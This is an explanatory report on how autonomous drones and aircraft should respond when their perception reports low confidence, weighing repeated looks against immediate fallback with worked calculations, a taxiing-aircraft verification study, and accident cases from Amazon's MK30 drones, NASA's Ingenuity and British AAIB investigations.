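Gradual blending avoids sudden switches, but the aircraft can still oscillate. When the F-16 pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently as control shifted between pilot and filter. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this with a stronger backup manoeuvre or by giving the filter more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

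Once Sinha and colleagues' method starts the fallback, it never returns to normal flight. This prevents repeated switching between the two, but a single false alarm ends the delivery.

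## Should the aircraft look again or fall back at once?

A drone should usually look again when its perception model reports low confidence, as long as it limits the number of looks and can still carry out its fallback after the last one. It should fall back at once if one more look would use up the room, height or battery that the fallback needs, or if another look can't remove the cause of the low confidence, such as a broken camera.

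### The case for another look

Many flags are false alarms, and a drone that falls back on a false alarm abandons its delivery unnecessarily. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the model was right on about three-quarters of the pictures that the monitors rejected. If a delivery drone with similar monitors flew home after every flag, roughly three out of four of those returns would be unnecessary.

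When one false alarm is enough to end a flight, even a low false-alarm rate can end many flights. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of its checks, and the checks are independent, a flight with 100 checks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

A fallback can also leave the drone stuck. *FLAP* (2026), which presents a route planner for drones with a limited field of view, points out that a backup trajectory is meant to keep the drone safe, not to improve its view. In narrow surroundings, a drone that relies on one can stay trapped in a small area. FLAP's planner instead moves the drone towards the known safe side, then turns it to observe the unknown side.

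### The case for falling back at once

Some causes of low confidence affect every picture the drone could take. Sinha and colleagues simulated 20 taxiing runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates got worse immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. A monitor might have noticed the problem in time, but another picture would have shown the same rain.

Rejecting doubtful outputs can work very well when stopping has little downside. Bhatt and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write driving plans for 50 scenes, and four of the plans broke traffic rules. All four had a score, based on the model's confidence, below 0.7, so a vehicle that refused plans below that threshold would have broken no rules. But the result means little without the number of good plans that also scored below 0.7, because a vehicle that refused every plan would have broken no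 rules either.

Falling back at once also leaves engineers with less to verify. If a drone may look again up to three times, choosing each time from the four recovery manoeuvres that Saxena and colleagues used, it can follow 84 different sequences, and its fallback has to work at the end of each one.

### When another look is worth its cost

These arguments fit together in a layered policy, in which the drone looks again a limited number of times and then falls back. Before each look, two conditions must hold:

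1. The look is expected to reduce the loss by more than the delay costs.
2. If the look does not help, the fallback is still available afterwards.

Decision theorists call the reduction described in the first condition the value of information. It is zero if no result of looking again would change what the drone does.

Suppose the fallback has an expected loss of F points, and carrying on after a successful look has an expected loss of G, which includes the risk that the new reading is wrong. The next look clears the flag with probability p and costs c points in time and added danger. The first condition then becomes

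p × (F − G) > c

Suppose the drone above the yard gets a penalty of 20 points for abandoning the delivery, 4 for delivering after a successful look, and 1 more for each look. Looking again is worthwhile if p, the chance that the look succeeds, is above 1/16, or about 6%, so a look with a small penalty can be a good choice even when it is unlikely to succeed.

Each failed look makes the next one less likely to succeed, because a flag that persists is more likely to have a lasting cause. Suppose that after the first flag, the cause is equally likely to be lasting or temporary, and that a temporary cause clears by the next look 70% of the time while a lasting one never clears.

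| Failed looks so far | Chance that the cause is lasting | Chance that the next look clears the flag | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 77% | 16% | 2.6 points |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 0.9 points |

The first two looks are each worth the 1-point penalty, but the third is not. The rule therefore sets the limit at two looks, so nobody has to choose it by intuition. The limit also depends on the fallback. If the only fallback is an emergency landing with an expected loss of 200 points, up to five looks are worth taking.

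Danger during the look favors falling back at once. If hovering low over the yard brings a 1% chance of an accident that loses 1,000 points, each look loses 11 points on average instead of 1. With the ordinary fallback, even the first look is then a bad choice.

Engineers could leave out the second condition and include the loss of the fallback in the sum. The drone's safety would then depend on probabilities such as p, which are hard to know and may come from the same perception model that reported low confidence. Whether the drone can still stop or climb away depends on distances, speeds and battery charge, which are easier to measure and check.

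### How many looks fit before the drone must brake

Suppose the drone flies at 10 m/s and detects something 30 m ahead with low confidence. It needs 10 m to brake, and its engineers want it to stop at least 5 m short of the obstacle. That leaves 15 m for looking. Each look takes 0.5 seconds, in which the drone covers 5 m, so it has time for three looks. If confidence is still low after the third, the drone has to brake immediately.

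In general, the number of looks is

n = (R − b − m) / (v × t), rounded down

where R is the distance at which the drone detects the obstacle, b the braking distance, m the margin, v the speed and t the time per look. The last look takes the place of the reaction time in the stopping distance.

Speed matters a great deal, because a faster drone needs more room to brake and covers more ground during each look. The table assumes the same braking strength, margin and time per look.

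| Speed | Braking distance | Left for looking | Covered per look | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 22.5 m | 2.5 m | 9 |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m | 5 m | 3 |
| 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 10.6 m | 6 m | 1 |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 0 |

At 15 m/s, the drone has to fall back at the first low-confidence flag. At 10 m/s, it has time for three looks, but all from the same direction. The object appears twice as large at 15 m as at 30 m, which helps if it was too small to recognise but doesn't help much against glare. Successive frames also share many of their errors, so three looks give less information than three independent ones would.

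A multirotor can often avoid the choice by braking and looking at the same time. If it starts to brake as soon as the flag appears, it stops in 2 seconds, which is enough time for four looks, and is then 20 m from the obstacle. If the first look clears the flag and the drone speeds up again, it is delayed by only about an eighth of a second. A complete stop followed by an equally quick return to full speed delays it by only 2 seconds.

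A drone tilts backwards to brake, so a camera fixed to its body may point above the obstacle. To keep the obstacle in view, the drone needs a camera mount that compensates for the tilt, or it has to brake more gently and start earlier.

### Battery and fixed-wing aircraft

The battery limits how long the drone hovering above the yard can keep looking. Suppose it has enough charge for 400 seconds, needs 300 seconds to fly home against the wind, and has to keep 60 seconds in reserve. That leaves 40 seconds, enough for four looks from new positions at 10 seconds each. In still air the flight home takes 200 seconds, which leaves time for 14 looks. The re-inspection in Sandino and colleagues' search flights added 223 seconds, which would be too long in either case.

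*Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) describes software that puts such limits into practice. In simulated flights, the aircraft flew a spiral search pattern when it returned and could not see its landing pad's marker. If the battery ran low during a mission, it flew back to the pad. If the charge became critically low, it landed where it was, because trying to return had become more dangerous. The battery level can therefore affect which fallback is best, as well as how many times the aircraft should look again.

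How many times a fixed-wing aircraft can look again depends on the room it needs to turn, which is about 41 m at 20 m/s and a bank of 45°. If it first detects a long wall at 30 m, it is too late to look again or fall back. If it detects the wall at 100 m and keeps a margin of 10 m, 49 m remain, which is enough for four half-second looks.

A fixed-wing aircraft can best gain time by circling. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) treats a circular path as the safe state in which an aircraft can wait for its next command. To abort a task, the software samples several points near the end of the current path segment and searches for a safe place to circle. The aircraft therefore always needs room to circle within reach, as well as clear air straight ahead.

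The aircraft can also take its second look by circling the spot. At 20 m/s, a circle with a radius of 41 m takes about 13 seconds, and a camera pointed inwards sees the spot from every side.

### Limits in systems that have flown

Several experimental drones already follow a layered policy, but engineers set its limits by judgement rather than by calculating the value of each look.

*Fly0* (2026) describes drones that follow written instructions to a target. Software works out which object the instruction refers to and stores its position as a point in space. In all the real flights, the drone kept flying towards this point while its last valid update was less than 4 seconds old, and requested a new update if one was late. After 4 seconds without a valid update, it hovered. If the service that interprets the scene was unavailable for more than 10 seconds, the drone returned home or began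 an assisted landing. In scenes with several similar objects, it also treated a large jump in the target's position as tentative until views from more than one position confirmed it.

These time limits would not suit every drone. At 10 m/s, a drone covers 40 m in 4 seconds and would hit the obstacle in the earlier example before it started to hover. The limits also apply only to late information, so a wrong update that arrives on time doesn't trigger them.

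The small drone in *Borrowed Eyes* (2026) gets its position from a camera on a four-legged robot. When a person or a stepladder blocked the view, the drone continued on its inertial sensors alone, and two timers limited how long this could last. In one flight, it received no position updates for 31.5 of 65 seconds but strayed at most 0.45 m from its planned path. In another, it tried to fly at a height of 2.5 m, where the robot's arm could not follow it, and an onboard failsafe landed it.

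On an earlier flight past the stepladder, the software accepted readings too easily when trying to find the drone again. It used the distance to the ladder's rail as the distance to the drone, which pulled the drone 0.68 m off course and triggered a safety handover. With a stricter test, the drone completed the flight. Waiting longer for a good reading was better here than accepting a bad one, but only because the drone could fly fairly accurately without position updates.

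When a drone reaches its limit on looking again, what it does next should be harmless. In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), a drone navigating without satellite positioning looked for flags that marked its waypoints. If it did not detect a flag where it expected one, it flew one square search pattern and then moved on to the next waypoint, so at worst it missed a flag. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, by contrast, the drone was forced to land after rejecting a tenth site, without confirmation that the ground below was safe.

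A drone can also fall back first and look again afterwards. *The ETH-MAV Team in the MBZ International Robotics Challenge* (2017) describes a drone that had to land on a moving platform. Below a set height, it used lidar to check whether the platform was where its tracking software estimated it to be. If a check failed, the drone climbed to a safe altitude and began a new search. This order suits the delivery drone too, because looking again from a safe height is less risky than doing so from just above the yard.

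### The taxiing study

The most detailed analysis of a layered policy is *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), which studies an experimental Boeing system that steers aeroplanes along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line from each camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

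The layered policy adds a guard, a runtime monitor that can reject an image. If the guard rejects one, the system reads the camera again. After M rejections in a row, the system aborts or enters a safe state.

#### From test images to a Markov model

Nobody can write down equations for every image a camera might take, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, sorted its answers into a few classes, and counted how often each true class led to each answer. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. The one for heading, converted into percentages, looks like this:

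| True heading | Images | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position, with five classes from far left to far right. Both tables feed into a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading from the tables, the controller chooses to go straight or turn, and the aircraft moves to a new position and heading. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far, the model enters an error state.

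A program called PRISM then calculates the probability of reaching an error state within N steps. This method, probabilistic model checking, accounts for every possible sequence, whereas a simulation only samples some of them. For one safety condition, a calculation over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

The first two steps can be worked out by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller has a 26.6% chance of making an unnecessary right turn, mostly because the network often misclassifies "straight" as "left". That turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. If the network returns "left" again and also places the aircraft on the centre line, the controller turns right once more and the aircraft exceeds its permitted angle. After the first wrong turn, the chance of exceeding the angle in this way or through a much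 rarer combination of errors is 3.7%. The chance of turning too far within two steps is therefore about 1%.

#### What the guard adds

The guard consists of rules about the activity of individual neurons in the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues found these rules by running the network on 5,554 other test images and looking for activity patterns that occurred when its error exceeded 1 m or 5°. One rule matched 755 of those images, and the network's error exceeded at least one of those limits on all 755.

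On the 11,108 images, the guard accepted 9,125 and rejected 1,983, or 17.9%. It did pick out errors. The network had classified the heading correctly on only 42% of the rejected images, compared with 70% of all images. But most of its errors remained:

| | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Position classified correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading classified correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
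| Average position error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |

When the aircraft was moderately to the right of the line, accuracy on accepted images was lower, at 62.8% instead of 65.8%. The paper states that the network never confuses left with right, but its counts include eight such position errors before the guard and two after it.

Small gains in accuracy can still matter, because an accident usually takes several errors in a row. In the two-step example, the guard lowers the probability of the first wrong turn from 26.6% to 23.7% and of the second from 3.7% to 1.8%, so the chance of turning too far falls from about 1% to 0.4%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also found that the guard lowered error probabilities over longer periods.

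#### How often the system runs out of looks

If readings are independent, the chance of M rejections in a row is 0.179^M, which is 0.57% for M = 3. The published code sets M to 10, which makes the chance about 3 in 100 million. The paper presents the very small probability of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well.

The probability is so small because the model treats every new reading as a fresh draw. A dirty lens or a wet taxiway would affect all ten. Suppose half of the rejections have such a lasting cause:

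| Rejections before aborting (M) | All rejections independent | Half have a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.57% | 9.0% |
| 10 | practically zero | 8.9% |

If half the rejections have a lasting cause, the chance of aborting at M = 3 is about 9%, or 16 times as high. A second reading greatly reduces the chance of aborting in both cases, but with lasting causes, going from three readings to ten reduces it very little. Developers could check which column is more realistic by recording how often one rejection follows another.

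The model also uses the same rejection rate in every state, although the guard rejected 21% of the images in which the aircraft headed straight and only 5% of those in which it headed left. At 21%, the probability of three rejections in a row is about 1% even if they are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

#### Assumptions and confidence intervals

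The analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions stay the same. If it starts to rain, the confusion matrices no longer describe the network's errors. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, and allows the aircraft only a few positions and headings.

More importantly for a drone, the model assumes that the aircraft doesn't move while the system reads the camera again, so looking again has no penalty. This assumption may be acceptable for an aircraft that taxis slowly, but a drone at 10 m/s would cover 50 m during ten half-second looks.

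The probabilities come from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true probability of an accident. The program they used could not go beyond N = 4 within two hours, and they got that far only by treating every kind of error that never occurred in their images as impossible. When they allowed for those errors, they obtained a result only for N = 3, for the easiest safety condition and without the guard. The results for longer journeys therefore have no confidence intervals.

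#### Stopping at the first rejection

Falling back every time would be impractical. Under the same model, an aircraft that stopped at the first rejected image would have an 86% chance of stopping within ten steps. With M = 3 and independent readings, the chance would be about 6%.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with a stricter monitor in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They worked out which sequences of estimates are safe for the taxiing aircraft, even if every estimate may be wrong. A monitor that permits only those sequences is guaranteed to keep the aircraft on the taxiway and within its permitted angle, as long as the models of the controller and the aircraft's motion are correct. However, for both versions of the network they tested, the probability that the estimates break the monitor's rules approaches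 100% as the journey gets longer. If every violation ended the journey, the aircraft would be safe but would rarely complete a long one.

### Evidence from flight

No published flight test appears to directly compare looking again with falling back at once. Such a test would trigger the same flags on the same drone, choose the response at random, and record accidents, completed deliveries and battery use.

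The closest comparison comes from a simulation in *AeroBelief* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a drone searches for a target among obstacles. Before each move, a network predicts how useful the view from each of up to six possible positions would be. If the predictions do not support one move clearly enough, the drone falls back on a simple geometric rule. With this method it completed 75% of 240 tasks, compared with 66% when it always followed the geometric rule.

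This supports checking before falling back, but the checks were calculations rather than new pictures, and the geometric rule only determined where the drone searched. Extra sensing when the fallback triggered made no clear difference in the simulations, and it used more time and battery.

### Matching the response to the cause

Without direct comparisons, the first response has to be chosen mainly by reasoning about what caused the low confidence. Saxena and colleagues' forest flights give this approach some support, because manoeuvres chosen to suit the image ended more failures than random manoeuvres did.

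| Cause | First response | Reason | If the flag remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Turn, or move sideways into space known to be clear | The sun will not move in time, but the camera can | Climb and look from above, then return home |
| Motion blur | Slow down and take another frame | A gust or sudden movement often passes within a second | Climb, because the wind may be too strong for a safe landing |
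| Unfamiliar scene | Move to a safe position, then look once from another height or ask a remote pilot | More pictures cannot replace missing training | Deliver elsewhere or return home |
| Sensor fault | Fall back at once, using other sensors | Every new picture comes from the same faulty sensor | Land at a prepared site |
| Fog | Fall back at once by slowing down or climbing, if the position estimate does not depend on the camera | Fog affects every viewpoint nearby and may outlast the battery | Return home or divert to a site outside the fog |

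The drone has to work out the cause before it can use such a table. Some causes leave simple traces. Glare produces large areas of pure white, a gyroscope records the shaking that blurs a picture, and a failed camera may send black or identical frames. Fog lowers the contrast across the whole picture, but a dirty lens can too. An unfamiliar scene may leave no trace except the flag.

If the drone above the yard can't identify the cause, it should stop descending and climb to a height from which it can safely fly home. At that height, it can look once or twice from different positions if the battery allows.

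## What do incidents in service show?

No published investigation appears to have traced a drone accident to a learned perception model that reported low confidence. Most documented cases involve simpler perception, such as laser rangefinders, satellite positioning or software that tracks patterns on the ground, and several happened on test flights. They are still useful because an aircraft needs a safe response when its perception fails, whatever kind of software it uses. In some cases the system gave no warning, in others it gave a warning but no safe response remained, and sometimes the fallback itself caused the damage.

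### Two drones that switched off in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones stopped their propellers during test flights in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was 217 feet (66 m) above the ground, and the second, four minutes later, was at 183 feet (56 m). According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which cites official documents that Bloomberg reviewed, faulty lidar readings made the software register a landing and shut down the propellers.

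A drone falling from 66 m hits the ground in about 4 seconds, which leaves almost no time to correct the mistake. Published accounts mention no warning before the shutdown. The drones made a confident error, like the perception model that classifies a pond as lawn, although a learned model does not seem to have been involved.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Accounts differ on what caused the false readings. Claims Journal reports that the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report shows no rain in the area that day. Amazon also paused its deliveries in January 2025 over concerns that dust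 was interfering with the altitude sensors, a problem it had discovered while flying in Arizona. Deliveries resumed in April.

DroneXL (2025) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude system on 12 March 2025. Amazon said it had used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident, but it declined to explain how. Its previous drone, the MK27, had squat switches, which are metal prongs that the ground pushes in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, cited by Futurism, the MK27's software confirmed a landing only when two of three sensors agreed. The ground cannot press a squat switch when the drone is 66 m up. A second lidar would have been weaker protection, because whatever caused the first to misread might have affected the second too.

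### A crane and two cables

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The morning was clear and calm, with 10 miles of visibility. According to the NTSB's factual report, copied in NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), Amazon's ground crews scanned the surrounding rooftops for obstacles twice a day. They missed the crane because it went up between 7:30 and 8:00, after their 6:58 scan, and the next scan was not due until about midday.

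The drones' own perception could have made up for the gap between scans. But according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the first drone flew level at about 200 feet (61 m) until its data stopped roughly 150 feet (46 m) from the crane. At the MK30's top speed of 73 mph (33 m/s), it would then have been 1.4 seconds from the crane, so any attempt to avoid it should already have begun. The factual report gives no probable cause and does not indicate whether either drone detected the crane.

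CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood* reports that Amazon, after an internal review, said it was confident that there was no issue with the drones or their technology. Amazon still added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Its conclusion that there was no issue is hard to reconcile with its claim that the MK30's perception system detects and avoids obstacles, unless the system isn't meant to detect cranes at cruising height.

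The second collision was probably easier to prevent than the first. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03, and the second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56:25. Seven minutes is plenty of time to ground the next drone if an operator treats the sudden loss of one as a warning for all others on the same route. The NTSB does not report whether Amazon's staff had noticed the loss by then.

Two more MK30s hit cables while climbing away after a delivery. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, a drone clipped an internet cable and damaged its propellers, then made a Safe Contingent Landing. In Huntington Woods, Michigan, on 20 November 2026, a drone hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. The customer, watching from below, realised that the drone was under the wire before the collision. Nobody was hurt in either accident. Three days after the Michigan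 crash, the NTSB had not decided whether to open a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026).

It is not public whether either drone's perception system detected the cable. Thin objects are difficult for other drones to detect too. In a voluntary safety report to the British programme CHIRP, a pilot described losing a drone above a river after its obstacle sensors failed to detect a thin branch.

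The cable accidents also weaken the case for climbing whenever the drone above the yard reports low confidence. The air it just descended through was clear, but only along the path it took. If the wind pushes it two metres sideways, a wire it passed on the way down may now be directly overhead. The drone should therefore climb back along its recorded path, or check the space above it before climbing.

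### Ingenuity's emergency landings on Mars

The best-documented failures of vision-based navigation happened on Mars. NASA's Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than 2 kg, made 72 flights there between 2021 and 2024. Signals take several minutes to travel between the planets, so nobody on Earth could steer it.

Ingenuity estimated its motion with a Kalman filter rather than a learned model. A Kalman filter is a standard method that combines measurements according to how uncertain each one is. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow Model* (2025) describes how the filter combined data from inertial sensors, an altimeter and a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software predicted where rocks and other features from earlier pictures should appear, compared this with where they did appear, and used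 the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

| Flight | Problem | Response | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One picture lost, then wrong timestamps on all later ones | Flight continued, and the software ignored the camera just before landing, as it always did | Safe, within about 5 m of the target |
| 53 | Too many lost pictures | Immediate automatic landing | Safe |
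| 71 | Too few features on the ground | Emergency landing | About 2.5 m/s sideways, with no apparent damage |
| 72 | Too few features on the ground | Planned descent continued | Fast sideways movement, and all four rotor blades broke |

On Ingenuity's Flight 6, in May 2021, the navigation system made things worse by correcting errors that did not exist. If an image's timestamp is off by 0.1 seconds while the helicopter is flying at 4 m/s, each feature appears 0.4 m from its expected place. The software treats this difference as a navigation error and adjusts its estimates. Ingenuity began to swing back and forth, tilting by more than 20°. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* credits the safe landing partly to a control system that could tolerate large timing errors. The software also helped by not using the camera in the last part of the descent, which ended the swinging.

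The team then changed the software to cope better with lost pictures, and the change worked for 46 flights. On Flight 53, in July 2023, the helicopter lost more pictures than the new software allowed. This triggered LAND_NOW, a program that landed the helicopter as soon as possible in any of a few dozen abnormal situations. *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built Ingenuity, reports that the flight lasted 74 seconds instead of the planned 136. In effect, the helicopter followed a layered policy, with a limit on lost pictures instead of on looks.

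An emergency landing worked less well when the ground had too few features for reliable navigation. On Flight 70, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of almost featureless sand it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). SpaceNews reports that the navigation system was starting to have trouble on that flight, and that this trouble triggered an emergency landing on the next. Ingenuity touched down at about 2.5 m/s sideways, five times the speed its engineers had designed it for, so its sideways motion carried 25 times as much energy as it would have at the design speed.

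This fallback depended on the missing information, because a gentle landing requires an accurate estimate of sideways speed, and Ingenuity relied on the camera for that. Ignoring the camera near the ground helped on Flight 6, but it can't remove an error that has already built up. With inertial sensors alone, an estimate that is wrong by 2 m/s when the camera drops out will still be wrong by about 2 m/s at touchdown.

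After Flight 71, the team planned a short vertical hop as a form of re-observation, to find out where the helicopter was. A similar hop had gone well after Flight 53, but the problem then was lost pictures, a temporary fault. This time, the sand around Ingenuity was still featureless. On Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, the helicopter climbed to 12 m and began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features. Hovering instead would not have been safe, because the helicopter would have drifted without an accurate speed estimate.

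According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways and tipped so abruptly that its blades snapped. The investigators had limited data and, according to SpaceNews, could not rule out fatigue or hidden damage from the previous flight, Flight 71. If there was such damage, the Flight 71 landing contributed to the loss even though it appeared harmless.

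The investigators recommended better navigation over terrain with few features and more robust handling of data after a fault. Researchers were already working on a related weakness, which was that Ingenuity's software assumed flat ground. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) is about removing that assumption so that a proposed larger Mars helicopter could fly over cliffs, craters and steep slopes.

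### Return-to-home without a compass

In two British accidents, the drone reported a clear error but its fallback no longer worked. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes one in Wallsend in December 2019. A DJI M600 Pro was surveying a construction site automatically when a GPS-compass error switched it to a mode that required manual control. By the time the pilot and observer realised it was not responding to the return-to-home function, the wind had carried it behind a line of trees. It hit the roof of a house and fell into the back garden.

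In Rugby in November 2021, a DJI Phantom 4 Pro lost its heading reference because of magnetic interference. A message on the controller prompted the pilot to fly manually, but he lost sight of the drone while reading it and a second message. He then commanded the drone to return home, but the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that it could not respond to that command without a heading reference.

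Both drones handed control to a person who could no longer see the aircraft when it needed steering. A drone that drifts at 5 m/s moves 100 m in 20 seconds. Listing the working fallbacks in such a warning would probably help, because the pilot wouldn't spend those seconds trying one that didn't work.

*Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (AAIB, 2026) describes an accident on Salisbury Plain in December 2025. During a test flight, a fault in a fixed-wing prototype's navigation module sent it out of its permitted area. The operator lost command and control, and the flight ended in a deliberate crash after confirmation that the drone was over safe ground. According to the AAIB, the operator responded by adding a clear alert for the remote pilot and logic that can switch to other navigation sources.

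### When the fallback does the damage

Amazon's Safe Contingent Landing caused an accident during a test in Pendleton on 21 February 2025. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how Amazon's staff placed a cart in the delivery area, then flew a second drone above an MK30 hovering there. The MK30 detected the second drone, descended and hit the cart on the way down. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unintended takeoff, began to swing and crashed.

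The NTSB attributes the accident to the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. It does not report whether the MK30 had detected the cart. The perception system may have missed it, or the landing software may have responded poorly to a correct detection. The drone descended to avoid a danger above it and moved towards another. If a drone cannot confirm that the space beneath it is clear, moving sideways or holding its height may be safer than descending.

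In the unplanned take-off in February, an MK30 failed to stay down after reaching the ground. The two MK30s in December, by contrast, had shut down because their software registered a landing that hadn't happened. The NTSB does not explain the February fault, and it may be unrelated to the December one, but any landing check can register a false landing or miss a real one. If engineers require more sensors to agree before the propellers stop, a drone is less likely to shut down in the air but more likely to keep its propellers running when it lies at an angle against a cart.

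Fallbacks can also interfere with each other. In Brixton, London, in January 2018, an Aeryon SkyRanger could not hold its position in winds above the manufacturer's limit. A position warning coincided with an automatic attempt to return home, and the combination triggered a software error. According to the AAIB, the drone then received a command to land although it was not above its home position, and it hit a tree. Testing each response separately might not have revealed the error.

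Cutting the motors has the clearest limits. In Durham in March 2025, one of 540 drones in a light show climbed away from the others. The operator, the manufacturer and the software developers agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its position and altitude estimates. At 196 m it was outside its permitted area, and its motors cut out automatically. According to the AAIB, people had been kept out of a 60 m wide strip around the flight area, but the drone landed in a hedge 50 m beyond it. On Salisbury Plain, the flight ended only after somebody had confirmed that the ground below was safe. An automatic cut-off needs an equivalent check, or an empty area large enough to contain a drone that has already strayed.

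### What conventional failures reveal about learned models

Ingenuity's feature tracker and the satellite receivers and compasses in the British drones are conventional systems. The landing check on the two MK30s that switched off apparently was too. Amazon's obstacle detection probably uses learned models, but the public reports on the incidents with the crane, the cables and the cart do not identify the component that failed.

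The conventional cases are good evidence about how well responses to a lost estimate work. A helicopter without an estimate of its sideways speed will land badly whether a feature tracker or a neural network lost it. Likewise, return-to-home fails without a heading, whatever caused the loss.

They are much weaker evidence about how often a drone will detect that its perception is wrong. Ingenuity's software could count the features it was tracking, so bland sand showed up as a low count. A neural network may give no such warning, because it can report high confidence even for an image with nothing useful in it. Undetected failures are therefore likely to be a greater problem with learned perception than Ingenuity's record suggests. But a learned model might have found usable patterns in the sand where the feature tracker found too few, and so might have avoided the emergency.

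### Why successful fallbacks rarely become public

US drone operators have to report an accident to the FAA if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting the drone, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. A drone that reports low confidence, climbs and flies home causes neither, so this rule doesn't require its operator to report the flight. The NTSB considered even the Waco accident, in which the fallback worked only after a collision, a "non-action event". That accident became widely known because CNBC obtained a video.

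Accident reports can't show a fallback's success rate if only its failures become public. Suppose one fallback triggers 1,000 times and works 99% of the time, while another triggers 20 times and works half the time. Each fails 10 times, so the two look equally reliable in the reports.

Amazon says incidents are extremely rare and that it flies nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. The number of flights helps estimate how often a delivery ends in an accident, but judging the safeguard would also require knowing how often the perception model reported low confidence, how the drone responded each time and what happened as a result.

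The available reports also vary in quality. For some minor accidents, the AAIB publishes a short entry based largely on the account of the person in charge of the drone. One describes a drone that lost its GPS position while filming inside a building, hit a wall and fell onto a film extra. The AAIB (2025) cautions that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of such entries.

NASA, unusually, published detailed accounts of Ingenuity flights that ended well despite a fault. Without those accounts, the only evidence about its emergency landings would be the hard landing on Flight 71, and LAND_NOW would look like a worse idea than it was.

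## How is the safeguard tested before it is relied on?

Engineers have to test the perception model, the monitor and the fallback together, because each part affects how much the drone depends on the others. A stricter monitor misses fewer errors but starts the fallback more often. A fallback that works well on a clear day may fail in the same fog that lowered the model's confidence.

### The hazard sum

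The number of dangerous events per flight hour is roughly

h = e × m + d × f

Here e is the number of perception errors per hour, and m is the share of them that the monitor misses. The drone starts its fallback d times per hour, and each fallback fails with probability f.

Suppose the delivery drone's perception model makes 0.01 errors per hour, or one every 100 hours, and the monitor misses 5% of them. The drone falls back 0.1 times per hour, and one fallback in 1,000 fails. The sum is then

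0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0005 + 0.0001 = 0.0006

or one dangerous event in about 1,700 hours.

The monitor catches only 0.0095 real errors per hour, so about nine in ten of these fallbacks are false alarms. Each fallback has the same small risk of failing, so more false alarms make the second term larger.

| Case | Missed errors per hour | Failed fallbacks per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
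| As above | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Stricter monitor: misses 1%, but the drone falls back once per hour | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Original monitor, but 2% of fallbacks fail in the conditions that raise flags | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |

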